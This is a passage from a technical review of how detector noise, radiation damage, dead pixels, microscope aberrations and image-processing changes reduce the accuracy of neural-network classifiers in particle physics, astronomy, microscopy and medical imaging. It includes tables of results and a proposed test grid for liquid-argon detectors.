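| 100 electrons of noise per pixel | Considerable drop | Efficiency within 3, data reduction within 6 |
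| Heaviest damage and 90 electrons of noise | – | Efficiency within 10, data reduction within 9 |
| One dead pixel | Scores within 1 | Not needed |

The heaviest radiation dose is typical of what the upgraded collider will deliver. A chip that started at 92% efficiency and kept its original weights would fall to between 32% and 62%. The chip never sends out data on the particles it wrongly discards, so those data are lost permanently. Retraining can fix the chip for future collisions, but it can't recover what was lost in the months before anyone noticed the problem.

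Retraining recovers most of this loss. Even if damage lowers performance by only 30 points, retraining restores at least 23 of them. The unrecoverable loss for this design is therefore at most 7 points, about as much as an ordinary design choice would cause. For example, weakening the magnetic field from 3.8 to 2 tesla lowers performance by up to 8 points, even when the network is retrained for the weaker field.

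A better network might recover some of those 7 points. *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues, 2026) used the same project's simulated data to compare networks given one charge profile with networks given eight, taken at successive moments. On undamaged sensors, balanced accuracy (the average of the three classes' accuracies) was about 81% with one profile and above 84% with eight. The sensor therefore records useful information that the small network never receives, and some of it may remain after radiation damage.

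### What the first real chip shows

All of these results assume that the simulated noise is right. Parpillon, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of a 28 nm smartpixels ASIC With On-Chip ML*, measured the noise on a real chip by injecting known charges into its pixels. The equivalent noise charge was 54.6 electrons, almost exactly the 55 predicted by circuit simulations. But the thresholds varied between pixels by 78 electrons, more than the 45 predicted and the 50 to 60 that Shekar and colleagues assumed. A flaw in the circuit that distributes the threshold voltages may have contributed to this variation, and the next version of the chip should fix it.

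The chip had no sensor attached, and a sensor adds noise. Circuit simulations predict 88 electrons of noise with a sensor. Combining this in quadrature with the 78 electrons gives 118, which is above the highest level in the noise test. Shekar and colleagues assumed only 55 electrons for a sensor of the same capacitance at −40 °C, so part of this excess may disappear when the chip runs cold.

The difference between 100 and 118 electrons of noise matters because it changes how often noise alone exceeds the lowest threshold, the charge at which a pixel counts as hit. The designers want this threshold at 400 electrons, four times the total noise, so that noise alone triggers a false hit in about 3 of every 100,000 decisions. With 118 electrons of noise, the threshold is 3.4 times the noise, and false hits become ten times as common. In an array of 256 pixels, the share of readouts with at least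 one false hit would rise from about 1% to 8%.

Raising the threshold is a reasonable option for a new sensor. Shekar and colleagues found that a threshold of up to 1,500 electrons lowers performance by less than 5 points after retraining. The loss will probably be larger on an old sensor, where less charge reaches each pixel and weak hits fall below the threshold.

Parpillon and colleagues also compared the output of the chip's network with a simulation of its logic. At a threshold of 1,000 electrons, the two agreed for 99% of inputs. At 400 electrons the agreement was poor, partly because noise made the output change faster than the test equipment could record. The comparison tests whether the chip computes what its designers intended, but not whether it classifies real particles correctly. Nobody has yet shown that retraining recovers as much performance on a real, irradiated sensor as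 it does with simulated damage. In the simulation, the retraining set has correct labels and exactly the same damage as the test set. Data from a real sensor would have neither, so the recovery in the table is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

### Retraining has a hardware cost

Retraining also requires a chip whose network can be replaced. This is easy for an ordinary network, whose weights are stored in rewritable memory. Bileska and colleagues studied a more compact kind built from logic gates, each of which combines two bits by a rule such as AND. At similar accuracy, their gate network needed about 19 times less circuitry than an ordinary one, but much of that reduction comes from fixing the gates permanently.

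The fixed version lost accuracy on damaged sensors, and unrestricted retraining restored it. However, making every gate rewritable took about 17 times as much circuitry as the fixed version. A version with three rewritable layers kept 99% of the retrained accuracy and used 37% as much circuitry as the fully rewritable version, or roughly six times as much as the fixed one.

The team also tried to save circuitry by predicting which gates would need to change. They simulated one level of radiation damage to choose the gates, then retrained only those gates for another level. This worked no better than choosing gates without any knowledge of the damage, even though both levels came from the same simulation.

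Radiation can also flip bits in the digital electronics. When Bileska and colleagues flipped 10% of the input bits, an extreme rate, the balanced accuracy of an ordinary network fell from 80% to about 36%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. The gate network fell from 81% to about 47%. Training with flipped bits raised the reduced accuracy to 46% for the ordinary network and 72% for the gate network.

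The difference may come as much from how each network encodes its inputs as from the gates. The ordinary network stores each input as an 8-bit number, so flipping the first bit changes the value by half its range. The gate network uses 100 bits per input, each showing whether the value exceeds one of 100 thresholds, so flipping one bit has little effect. How much retraining can recover therefore depends partly on choices made before the fault occurs.

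### Galaxies with a shorter exposure

The galaxy study tested a much larger change in noise. Ćiprijanović and colleagues took galaxies from IllustrisTNG100, a simulation of how galaxies form. They labelled them as spirals, ellipticals or mergers (colliding pairs), using a formula based on the distribution of light in each galaxy. Mergers were rare, so the team added flipped and rotated copies of them, which raised the number of mergers from 2,542 to 12,710 and the total number of images to about 35,000. They used 70% of the images for training and 20% for testing.

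Each image has 100 × 100 pixels in three colours. The networks learned from labelled ten-year images, and some also trained with domain adaptation on unlabelled one-year images. The test used both ten-year and one-year images.

| Network | Training | Accuracy, ten-year images | Accuracy, one-year images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (11.2 million weights) | Ordinary | 72% | 43% |
| ResNet18 | With domain adaptation | 82% | 66% |
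| ConvNet (1.2 million weights) | Ordinary | 70% | 48% |
| ConvNet | With domain adaptation | 69% | 57% |

An accuracy of 43% is only seven percentage points better than a program would score by labelling every image a merger, since mergers make up 36% of the images. ResNet18 came close to doing this. In a random sample of 250 galaxies, it labelled 88% of the one-year images as mergers. An astronomer who used it to measure how often galaxies collide would get a figure more than twice the true one.

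Domain adaptation helped ResNet18 regain 23 points on the one-year images, partly by improving how it handled noise and partly by preventing overfitting, which means fitting the training images too closely to do well on new ones. Preventing overfitting also raised its accuracy on the ten-year images. ConvNet did not get this second benefit and recovered only 9 of the 22 points it had lost. How much of the loss is unrecoverable remains unknown for both networks.

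The same formula also generates the noise in both sets of images, at two different levels. Ćiprijanović and colleagues point out that the gap could be larger if the two sets had different kinds of noise, as a simulation and a real camera may.

Another weakness is that every network in the study started from the same random seed. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests how much this could matter. In *SIDDA*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2025) used three seeds to train a convolutional network on galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, then tested it on newer images from the DESI Imaging Surveys. The uncertainty across seeds was 0.3 points on Sloan images and 2.3 points on DESI images. A single run can therefore be off by several points on images that differ from the training data. That is far too little to explain a 29-point fall, but it makes the difference between 43% for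 ResNet18 and 48% for ConvNet hard to interpret.

### What newer galaxy studies add

The 2025 study used two real surveys labelled by volunteers, which makes its results more relevant to practice. Accuracy fell from 81% on the old survey to 71% on the new one, and domain adaptation raised it to 78%. The newer images are of higher quality, so moving to a better telescope can also reduce a classifier's accuracy. But the surveys also differ in colour filters and in how faint and distant their galaxies are, so the instrument does not account for the whole loss.

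The loss also depends strongly on the network. In *E(2) Equivariant Neural Networks for Robust Galaxy Morphology Classification*, Pandya, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary convolutional network with networks whose kernels have rotation and mirror symmetry built in. They trained them all on real galaxy images in ten classes, then added noise to the test images. The first column gives the noise as a percentage of the image's total signal.

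| Added noise | Ordinary network | Best symmetric network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 95% |
| 25% | 82% | 95% |
| 50% | 66% | 90% |
| 75% | 16% | 65% |

The ordinary network lost only 3 points at the first step but 50 at the last. A test with only mild noise would therefore be a poor guide to losses at higher noise levels.

The table also helps to separate the two kinds of loss. At 75% noise, one network was right 65% of the time, so the images must still have contained enough information for that accuracy. At least 49 of the points that the ordinary network lost were therefore recoverable, and recovering them did not even require noisy training images. (Some networks for liquid-argon detectors have likewise withstood simulated detector changes without retraining.)

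*Performance of morphological classifiers for galaxy mergers* (2026) also found large differences between types of classifier in how well merger samples kept their purity on galaxies from another simulation. A random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a Swin transformer, which is not a convolutional network, stayed reliable out to a redshift of about 0.76, while three convolutional networks and a galaxy classifier called Zoobot got worse. More distant galaxies look smaller and fainter, so this is only an indirect test of a noisier detector.

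*Mock Observations* (2025), which also used galaxies from TNG100, reports a milder result. Adding blur, sky background and instrument noise left the assigned class unchanged for 92% of the galaxies. This figure is not directly comparable with the 43% above, because it measures how often the network gives the same answer with and without these effects, and both answers can be wrong. Still, it shows that observational effects need not ruin a classifier, even for galaxies from the same simulation.

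*Machine learning technique for morphological classification of galaxies from SDSS. IV* (2026) lists image artefacts among the main causes of wrong labels in real images. The other causes, which would remain even with a defect-free instrument, are foreground stars, faint tidal structures, projection effects and inherently ambiguous galaxies.

### The worst possible pixel

Dead pixels barely affected the chip, but altering a single pixel caused ResNet18 to misclassify nearly every galaxy tested. The results differ at least partly because of how the second test chose its pixel.

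Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method for everyday photographs. It relies on differential evolution, a form of trial and error that needs only the network's output scores:

1. The program starts with 400 candidates, each consisting of a pixel position and a new colour for that pixel.
2. It creates 400 new candidates by combining the positions and colours of randomly chosen old ones.
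3. Each new candidate competes with one old candidate, and the program keeps whichever brings the network closer to a wrong answer.
4. It repeats the last two steps up to 100 times.

An attack that changes only one pixel, but by any amount, fooled a network on 16% of large photographs from the ImageNet collection. It fooled three networks on 23% to 35% of the small photographs in the standard CIFAR-10 test set.

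Ćiprijanović and colleagues ran up to 80 rounds of this search on 150 randomly chosen galaxy images. They flipped 136 (91%) to a wrong class, both with and without domain adaptation. For ConvNet, they flipped 134.

Domain adaptation did make the search take longer. The flipped images were also 2.3 times farther from the originals in the network's latent space, the 256 values computed just before the final scores. The team takes this greater distance as a sign of robustness, but it is weak evidence because distances in two separately trained networks need not have the same scale. The average distance between ten-year images and the noisier one-year images also grew by half, even though the network had become better at classifying the one-year images.

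A second search on galaxies, by Pandya and colleagues (2023), gave a very different result. It used 400 candidates and up to 200 rounds on each of 3,542 real images.

| Study | Input | Change to one pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Simulated charge, summed into 13 numbers | Set to zero at various places | Scores within 1 point |
| Ćiprijanović and colleagues | Simulated galaxies | Worst position and value found in 80 rounds | 91% of 150 images flipped |
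| Pandya and colleagues | Real galaxies | Worst position and value found in 200 rounds | 1.8% to 3.6% of 3,542 images flipped, depending on the network |

The first two results are compatible, because one describes typical defects and the other describes the worst defect that a program could find. The two galaxy studies do conflict. Both looked for the worst pixel in each image, but the study that searched for longer found far fewer cases where changing that pixel altered the classification. So not all galaxy classifiers are extremely sensitive to one pixel.

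ConvNet uses max pooling, so a single extreme pixel can pass through to the later layers. The networks in the 2023 study average each patch, which dilutes such a pixel. This difference could matter, but the images and the training also differ, and no experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

### What this means for real defects

The 91% measures how often the search succeeded, not how likely a cosmic ray is to change a label. If the search tried 400 candidates per round, as the original method does, 80 rounds allowed 32,000 attempts per image. Even if a random change to a random pixel changed an image's label only once in 13,500 tries, blind guessing would succeed within 32,000 attempts for about 91% of images. The result is therefore compatible with a tiny risk from real cosmic rays, though it doesn't rule out a larger one.

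Ordinary image processing may lower the risk further. The galaxy team clipped the brightest 0.1% of pixel values, which is ten pixels in a 100 × 100 image. Clipping would reduce a hot pixel in the raw image to about the value of the tenth-brightest pixel. The description of the method suggests that the search altered the images after this step. If so, it could use values that a real hot pixel would no longer have.

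The chip tolerates dead pixels largely because they rarely fall inside a cluster. Shekar and colleagues assumed that fewer than 1% of pixels are defective, or about one in each array of 273. If a cluster covers five pixels, a randomly placed dead pixel falls inside it about 2% of the time. Even if the network misclassified all of those clusters, its efficiency would fall by at most about 2 percentage points. The same argument applies to any detector whose objects cover few pixels and whose defects are rare and scattered. It is much weaker for a galaxy or a long particle track, which covers many pixels and is more likely to include a dead one.

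The chip test did not include hot pixels, which are a greater danger. A hot pixel far from the cluster would still raise one of the 13 sums and could make the cluster look wider or like two clusters. None of the three tests included blocks of neighbouring dead channels. If a whole line of 21 pixels fails, one of the chip's 13 sums becomes zero for every particle, and a cluster that crosses the line appears to have a gap. To test for such faults, researchers could copy the sizes and positions of defects from a real instrument's records into the test images and count how many labels change.

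## Can failures be predicted from the physics of the instrument before the model is used?

If an equation describes what the instrument does to an image, researchers may be able to compare the equation for the training images with the one for the new images and estimate in advance whether the network will still classify accurately. This would avoid simulating every possible change to the instrument and running the network on the results, which would take far too long.

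Rangel DaCosta and Scott (2025), in *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM*, tested this idea on more than 12,000 networks. They simulated transmission electron microscope images of nanoparticles, clusters of atoms two to five nanometres wide, on a thin sheet of carbon. The networks did segmentation rather than classification, labelling each pixel as particle or background.

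### How a microscope transfers detail

The microscope sends a beam of electrons through a sample so thin that it absorbs almost none of them. The atoms slightly delay the electron wave, and the lens has to turn these delays into differences in brightness. A perfect lens in perfect focus does this so poorly that the particles are almost invisible. Microscopists therefore focus slightly above or below the sample, which is called defocus. Lens flaws called aberrations also change the contrast. In spherical aberration, for example, the edge of the lens bends electrons too strongly.

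Any image is a sum of regular ripples, some coarse and some fine. The contrast transfer function *T*(*q*) gives the strength with which ripples of spatial frequency *q* (the number of ripples per nanometre) reach the image:

*T*(*q*) = 2 *A*(*q*) *E*(*q*) sin χ(*q*).

*A* is 1 for ripples that pass the microscope's aperture and 0 for finer ones. *E* describes a gradual loss of fine detail because electrons of slightly different energies focus at slightly different distances. The phase shift χ depends on the defocus and the aberrations. With only a defocus Δ*f*, χ = πλΔ*f* *q*², where λ is the electron wavelength, about 0.002 nanometres at the 300 kilovolts used in the study.

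For ripples spaced 0.2 nanometres apart, close to the spacing of atomic planes in many crystals, 10 nanometres of defocus makes χ about π/2, so its sine is about 1 and the ripples appear at full strength. At 20 nanometres, χ is about π, so the sine is about zero and the ripples vanish. At 30 nanometres, they return with the opposite sign, so bright rows become dark and dark rows bright. A focus change of only 10 nanometres can therefore remove the pattern that a network has learned to detect.

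The damping *E* is much gentler. With the 1-nanometre focal spread used in the simulations, it leaves 99% of the contrast at a spacing of 0.2 nanometres, 83% at 0.1 and 5% at 0.05. The sine causes most of the difference between two focus settings.

### Two numbers for comparing settings

Rangel DaCosta and Scott reduce each pair of microscope settings to two numbers. The first, ε, measures how much information a setting transfers, as a share of what the damping would allow:

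ε = ∫|*T*|² d*q* / ∫|*E*|² d*q*.

The second, σ, measures how far the test setting transfers the same frequencies as the training setting. With *T* for training and *T*′ for testing,

σ = ∫|*T*||*T*′| d*q* / ∫|*T*|² d*q*.

The factor of 2 in *T* cancels in σ but has to be left out of ε for the result to lie between 0 and 1.

A simple case has three equally wide frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and no damping. The training setting transfers them at strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so ε is (0.64 + 0.36 + 0)/3, or 0.33. The table compares this setting with three test settings. Δε is the test value of ε minus the training value.

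| Test setting | Coarse, medium, fine | ε | Δε | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar focus | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Different focus | 0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Almost in focus | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.03 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

The second row shows why one number isn't enough. The images carry as much information as the training images, but most of it is in fine detail that was missing from the training images. The order of training and testing matters too. If the network is instead trained almost in focus and tested at the original setting, Δε becomes +0.30 and σ rises to 2.2. In that case, the network has learned from faint traces of each pattern, which are clear in the test images.

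### What the networks did

Rangel DaCosta and Scott first varied only the defocus. They trained 3,520 networks, each at one of eleven values between −25 and +25 nanometres, and tested every network at all eleven. Networks generally performed best at values close to the one they were trained at. In-focus images were usually the hardest, whatever the training defocus. Networks trained on in-focus images learned slowly and often failed to converge, and they almost always did better on defocused images than on in-focus ones.

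Networks also performed only slightly worse when the defocus changed sign, say from +10 to −10 nanometres, which is surprising because this swaps bright and dark. Both ε and σ ignore the sign of *T*, so they correctly predict that the swap does little harm, but they can't account for the small loss in performance.

The second experiment added four kinds of lens aberration, with random strengths. Of 4,096 networks, 3,089 met the threshold loss of 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the kind of image they were trained on. The team tested each of these on up to 32 new settings, for a total of 72,864 evaluations. The loss rose smoothly as σ fell, and also rose when the new images carried much less information than the training images. Performance hardly changed when σ was near 1 and Δε was small. When Δε was large and positive, the networks could do better than on their own training images.

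This is good evidence that the two numbers can rank settings by risk. A laboratory that knows its microscope's aberrations could calculate σ for planned settings without labelled images. But Rangel DaCosta and Scott present the relation as a scatter plot, with no fitted formula for the expected loss, so the laboratory could tell which settings are riskier but not how many particles the network would miss. The plot also omits the quarter of the networks that fell short of the standard. Networks learned more easily at high ε, so the omitted networks were probably trained at the least informative settings, where the relation has been tested least.

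All the images were simulated without modelling the detector. Every image had the same electron dose, so the study does not cover changes in noise. Rangel DaCosta and Scott expect that detector blur could be included in *T* as another factor. Such a factor would not be enough for dead channels or calibration drift, which depend on position in the image rather than spatial frequency. Noise would need a different measure, because a ripple can pass through the lens at full strength and still be hidden by noise.

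The method failed when the sample changed. The team trained another 4,608 networks on particles with different elements and crystal structures, and weighted *T* by the frequencies at which each structure scatters electrons. The loss no longer varied smoothly with the two numbers, even when the team kept the chemistry the same. The team also tried a general statistical distance between sets of images. A larger distance corresponded to a larger change in performance, but the team could not tell from it whether the network would get better or worse.

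The effect of an artefact depends on the network as well as the instrument. *Physics-Aligned Self-Supervised Learning for Scientific Imaging* (2026) compared networks that estimate a crystal's orientation from diffraction images, which record the pattern of radiation the crystal scatters. The same blur raised the average error from about 5° to 16° for a network pretrained with augmentations suited to diffraction, and from about 11° to more than 26° for the same type of network pretrained with augmentations meant for ordinary photographs. A prediction based only on an equation for the blur would be the same for both networks.

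### Corruptions added to finished images

When no equation predicts how much accuracy a classifier will lose, researchers can add artefacts to good images and count the classifier's errors. The labels stay the same because the object has not changed. The most common way to add artefacts is to alter the finished image.

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a benchmark of this kind built from 12 medical datasets. Its corruptions suit each type of image, with air bubbles and stain deposits for tissue slides, speckle noise for ultrasound, and dark corners for photographs of skin. Each corruption has five levels of severity. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets.

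| Network | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 78.9% | 72.0% |

DenseNet121 was slightly more accurate than the transformer on the original images but almost 13 points less accurate on the corrupted ones, so accuracy on clean images predicted robustness poorly.

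It is less clear what the scores on corrupted images mean for a hospital, because they give equal weight to five levels of severity, although a scanner may produce the mildest level every day and the worst one never. The levels also differ between benchmarks. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared two widely used programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and found that the same level means a different blur in each. Even within one program, the steps between levels were uneven. They propose keeping the levels but reporting how much each one changes the pixels, and sorting corruptions by cause as well as appearance. Defocus, movement and smoothing software all blur an image, but a network that copes with one may fail on another.

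Newer benchmarks solve some of these problems. For *MedQ-Deg* (2026), three radiologists viewed each corruption at gradually increasing strength and marked the highest level that leaves the diagnostic features intact and the level at which diagnosis becomes difficult but still possible. These levels have a medical meaning, but they do not show how often a scanner reaches them, and a network may fail long before a radiologist notices a problem.

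Other benchmarks still use generic corruptions. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses one set of seven corruptions for images as different as blood cells and chest X-rays. One of them is zoom blur, which imitates a camera lens zooming during the exposure, something no X-ray machine does.

### Why noise added afterwards can be wrong

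Even a well-chosen corruption can be unrealistic if it is added at the wrong stage, because noise added to a finished image has not gone through the camera's processing.

Many cameras finish processing an image with gamma correction, which brightens dark areas. Suppose for simplicity that it takes the square root of each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensor noise of 0.01 then becomes 0.025 where the raw value is 0.04, but only 0.006 where it is 0.64. A typical corruption program adds noise of equal strength everywhere, which would be too weak in the dark areas or too strong in the bright ones.

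If software smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block, the standard deviation of independent noise drops to a third. Neighbouring pixels now share six of their nine inputs, so two thirds of their remaining noise variance is common to both. The noise then forms soft blotches, which a network can mistake for faint objects more easily than it can single bright pixels.

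Oala and colleagues call a test image physically faithful if the processing in question could have produced it from some raw sensor image. To make such images, they collected 1,488 raw images from a microscope and a drone and wrote their own processing software. They processed each image with every combination of three methods of filling in colours, two of sharpening and two of removing noise, which gave 12 versions of each.

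They trained a network on each of the 12 versions and tested it on all 12. For comparison, they applied a standard set of corruptions at medium severity to the finished images, leaving out irrelevant ones such as snow. One task was to classify white blood cells. The other was segmentation, which meant marking the cars in drone images and was scored by the overlap between the marked and true areas.

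| Task and score | Same processing as in training | Other processing | Corrupted finished images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars, overlap | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

For blood cells, the average loss from the corruptions was more than 13 times the loss from different processing. Although the average loss from different processing was low, one combination of processing steps did serious harm. The two tests would also lead to different choices of network. In the blood-cell task, none of the three training versions that did best with other processing was among the best three on the corrupted images.

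The table does not prove that corruption benchmarks exaggerate the danger from real instruments. All 12 versions use the same raw images, so the sensor and optics never change. Medium severity is also an arbitrary level, and Oala and colleagues say that a direct comparison is impossible. It is safer to conclude that the two kinds of test measure different things. A laboratory about to replace its processing software should run its stored raw images through the new software, which takes almost no work. If it expects a noisier sensor, it needs to add noise to the raw images and process them again.

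### Searching for the most dangerous settings

Twelve versions cover only a small part of what processing software can do, since settings such as the black level (the offset that the software subtracts) can take any value. Oala and colleagues therefore made every processing step differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a tiny change in any setting affects the network's error. Ordinary training uses such calculations to adjust the network's weights and reduce the error. Here the weights stay fixed, and the program adjusts the camera settings to increase the error. It looks for settings that minimise

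λ‖*V* − *V*′‖² − *L*(*V*′, *Y*),

where *V* is the normal image, *V*′ the image with altered settings, *Y* the correct label and *L* the network's error. (This λ is a weight chosen by the user and has nothing to do with wavelength.) The first term penalises visible changes to the image. A smaller λ allows larger changes.

Like the one-pixel attack on galaxy images, the search finds a worst case, but it applies one set of altered settings to all images, as a misadjusted camera would. The black level and noise removal were the riskiest settings for the blood-cell classifier. The segmentation network was less sensitive.

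The size of the change in the image was a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. At one value of λ, altering the smoothing changed the images almost twice as much as altering the black level, but the loss of accuracy was about a third smaller. Altering the sharpening also changed the images but did not reduce accuracy. This weakens the case for comparing corruptions only by how much they change the pixels. For a laboratory using this classifier, a drifting offset deserves more attention than a change in sharpness.

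Aversa (2024), in *Integration of Physical Prior Knowledge in Machine Learning Imaging Workflows*, applied the same approach to a satellite camera that had not yet been built. He degraded raw drone images to imitate the camera's sensor and optics, then tested a segmentation network on the results. This gave the lowest resolution and the lowest signal-to-noise ratio at which the network still worked. The method works because drone images show more detail than satellite images, and software can't add detail that the original image lacks.

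### Faults that the processing hides

Injecting artefacts before an image is processed also shows which ones the processing removes. In *PHOEBI*, Baranwal, Hasan and Vyas (2026) studied classifiers that list the bacterial species in a microscope image. Their software first estimates the slowly varying background light and divides it out. They inserted seven artefacts before this step and ran three classifiers on 4,000 images. The table gives the largest loss among the three classifiers, in percentage points of F1, a score that combines purity and completeness.

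| Artefact | Instrument fault | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness ramp across the image | Misaligned condenser | 0.1 |
| Dark edges | Objective or condenser aperture | 0.3 |
| Whole image too dark | Lamp or exposure time | 2.2 |
| Altered brightness curve | Camera response | 0.8 |
| Blur | Focus drift | 8.3 |
| Random noise | Different camera or gain | 35.3 |
| Stronger compression | Capture software | 33.4 |

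The background correction explains much of the resistance to uneven light. When the team retrained without it, one classifier lost 13.6 points to dark edges, compared with less than 1 point with the correction. A test that darkened the edges after the correction would have shown a danger that the real pipeline removes.

Two things limit what the table can show. The classifiers scored only 61% to 67% on clean images, and reporting all six species in every image would have scored 59%, so mild faults may have had little room to lower the scores. The "raw" images were also colour JPEG files, so the microscope's camera had already processed and compressed them, and the noise test still adds noise after that processing. The strongest noise was 25 grey levels out of 255, and it is impossible to say how realistic this is without a measurement from a second camera.

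### Testing a closed model on a hospital's own scans

A hospital that buys a commercial model usually gets neither the training images nor the weights, so it cannot calculate σ or search for dangerous settings. It can still degrade its own scans and check how the model's output changes. Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024) developed such a test for computed tomography (CT) in *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*. The test needs a few dozen scans on which an expert has marked the organs or tumours.

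A CT scanner measures how many X-rays get through the body from many directions. Software arranges these measurements in a table called a sinogram and calculates the image from it. The measurements are noisier when fewer X-rays arrive. Water absorbs X-rays at about 0.18 per centimetre, so only about exp(−4), or 1.8%, are left after 22 centimetres. Of 100,000 photons, about 1,830 arrive, with random fluctuations of 2.3%. At a tenth of the dose, 183 arrive and the fluctuations grow to 7.4%. Directions in which the body is thicker are noisier still, and calculating the image spreads their noise along lines, so the finished scan has textured noise that varies from place to place.

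The benchmark in *RobustMedSAM* (2026) uses Poisson noise for CT images, although that distribution fits photon counts and not the finished image. MRI poses a similar problem because the scanner records spatial frequencies, so a fault in a few readings can affect the whole image. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) therefore tests artefacts in the frequency data as well as in the image.

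Highton and colleagues reproduce the noise of a particular scanner in five steps:

1. Remove the existing noise from a scan.
2. Calculate the sinogram that a scanner would have recorded for the clean image.
3. Add photon noise and electronic noise to it, and calculate the image again.
4. Adjust the simulated dose, the electronic noise and the number of directions until the texture matches the noise removed in step 1.
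5. Lower the simulated dose to make the scan noisier.

They also measured how noisy the scans in a public collection were and used this to weight the results. Scans with noise of 10 units on the CT brightness scale got a weight of 0.221, those with 20 units 0.044 and those with 50 units 0.006. Higher levels got a weight of zero. If a model's score falls by 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40 at 10, 20 and 50 units, the weighted average loss is 0.04. An older formula, which multiplies the weight by two thirds at each successive level, would give 0.13, mostly because of the 50-unit noise, which rarely occurs.

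The team tested the method on 30 liver scans and 30 lung scans. For the liver, one network reached an overlap score of 0.81 on normal scans. Restricting its input to the brightness range of the liver, a common step in CT software, raised the score to 0.91 but also raised the weighted loss from noise from 0.12 to 0.22. A hospital that compared the two versions only on good scans would choose the one that degrades more when the scanner deteriorates. Robustness to one artefact also did not guarantee robustness to another. For lung nodules, the detection network RetinaNet lost almost nothing to noise but about a third of its score to the streaks from simulated metal implants.

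To imitate a patient who moves, Highton and colleagues tilted part of the scan, which left a sharp break between two slices. Some networks did better when the break lay right next to a nodule, because it marked the edge they had to detect. This improvement came from the design of the test, so the researchers recommend placing artefacts at random.

The demonstration was easier than the intended use because the scans came from public collections and the team had trained the networks itself. The team checked that the simulated noise resembles real noise, but not that the predicted losses match those on scans that are actually noisier. Most of the team works for a company in this business, which is another reason to want an independent check of those predictions.

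### A worked test grid

The same approach suits detectors in physics laboratories, which usually have better calibration records than hospitals. The table outlines a test for a network that classifies particle images from a liquid-argon time projection chamber. In each row, the lowest strength is a normal value, the middle one is a serious but plausible fault, and the highest shows how close the network is to failing. The values come from SBND, ICARUS and MicroBooNE where those experiments have measured them, and the rest are examples. A real test would use one detector's records.

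| Artefact | Three strengths | Where to insert it | Calibration record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge lost during drift | Electron lifetime of 8, 4 and 2.5 ms | Before the noise | Track charge against drift time |
| Different gain in each channel | Spread of 0.24%, 1% and 2% | At the amplifier | Injected test charges |
| Weak quarter of the detector | Loss of 5%, 15% and 30% | At the wires | Charge of cosmic-ray tracks |
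| Independent noise | 388, 485 and 582 electrons | At the amplifier | Readings without a signal |
| Noise shared by 64 channels | 1, 1.5 and 2 times the measured level | Before the noise filter | Correlations between channels |
| Dead channels | Current list, one more block of 32, 10% of all channels | Before the software fills gaps | List of faulty channels for each run |

The strengths describe the whole detector, so the simulation must not count an effect twice. If the simulated images already contain 388 electrons of noise, reaching 582 requires adding another 434 in quadrature. The standard ICARUS simulation also already assumes an electron lifetime of 3 milliseconds, so a lifetime of 8 milliseconds would make the farthest tracks 23% brighter than in training before any correction. If the experiment corrects for the lifetime, the test should include that correction and insert only the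 error that remains after it.

After inserting a fault, the testers run the usual filtering and calibration, then the network at the threshold the experiment uses. With 10,000 signal images and an efficiency of 90%, the statistical uncertainty of one result is 0.3 percentage points. Every test uses the same simulated particles, so the difference between two results is often more precise. The testers repeat the test several times, placing the weak quarter and the extra dead block at random each time.

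The grid has 18 tests. Testing all 15 pairs of artefacts at their middle strengths is also worthwhile, because losses from separate faults do not simply add up. Where the loss is too large for the experiment, the next step is to retrain on the faulty images.

The records also show how long each fault lasts. Suppose that the lifetime is 8 milliseconds for 90% of the year, 4 for 9% and 2.5 for 1%, and that the network loses 0, 3 and 12 percentage points of efficiency at those lifetimes. The average loss over the year is 0.4 points, which may be acceptable, but the loss is 12 points for a measurement that relies on the worst few days.

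A fault that has already happened, such as the charge loss of up to 15% in one quarter of SBND, can test the grid itself. Physicists can insert the same loss into simulated cosmic-ray tracks and see how far the network's average score moves. If real tracks from that quarter, recorded before the repair, differ from those elsewhere by a similar amount, the inserted fault is a reasonable copy of the real one. (Engineers at particle colliders also insert defects into monitoring data, to test whether their software raises an alarm.)

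## Why do simulated training images miss what real detectors do?

A test grid can include only faults that physicists have measured or thought of. Simulated training images have the same weakness, because a simulation program produces only what its developers put into it. Any other fault first appears in the network's input when it processes real data.

### What simulations leave out

Some simulations lack realistic noise. The MicroBooNE team trained the networks in *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Neutrino Events* (Acciarri, Adams and colleagues, 2016) before it had finished simulating the noise in its detector.

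Other simulations include an effect but fix its strength. *First application of the optimised next neighbour cleaning to data* (2026), a study of Cherenkov telescope images, used showers simulated at a single angle, 20 degrees from the vertical, and a single noise level, although both vary in real observations. *Evaluating the scientific potential and performance of Gammalearn on LST-1 observations* (Grolleron, Plard and colleagues, 2025) gives the light of the night sky as 1.76 photoelectrons per pixel when the LST-1 telescope points at the Crab Nebula, and 2.34 when the Moon is also up. The team can simulate both levels, but fog on the camera and changes in the clarity of the air are difficult or too slow to simulate.

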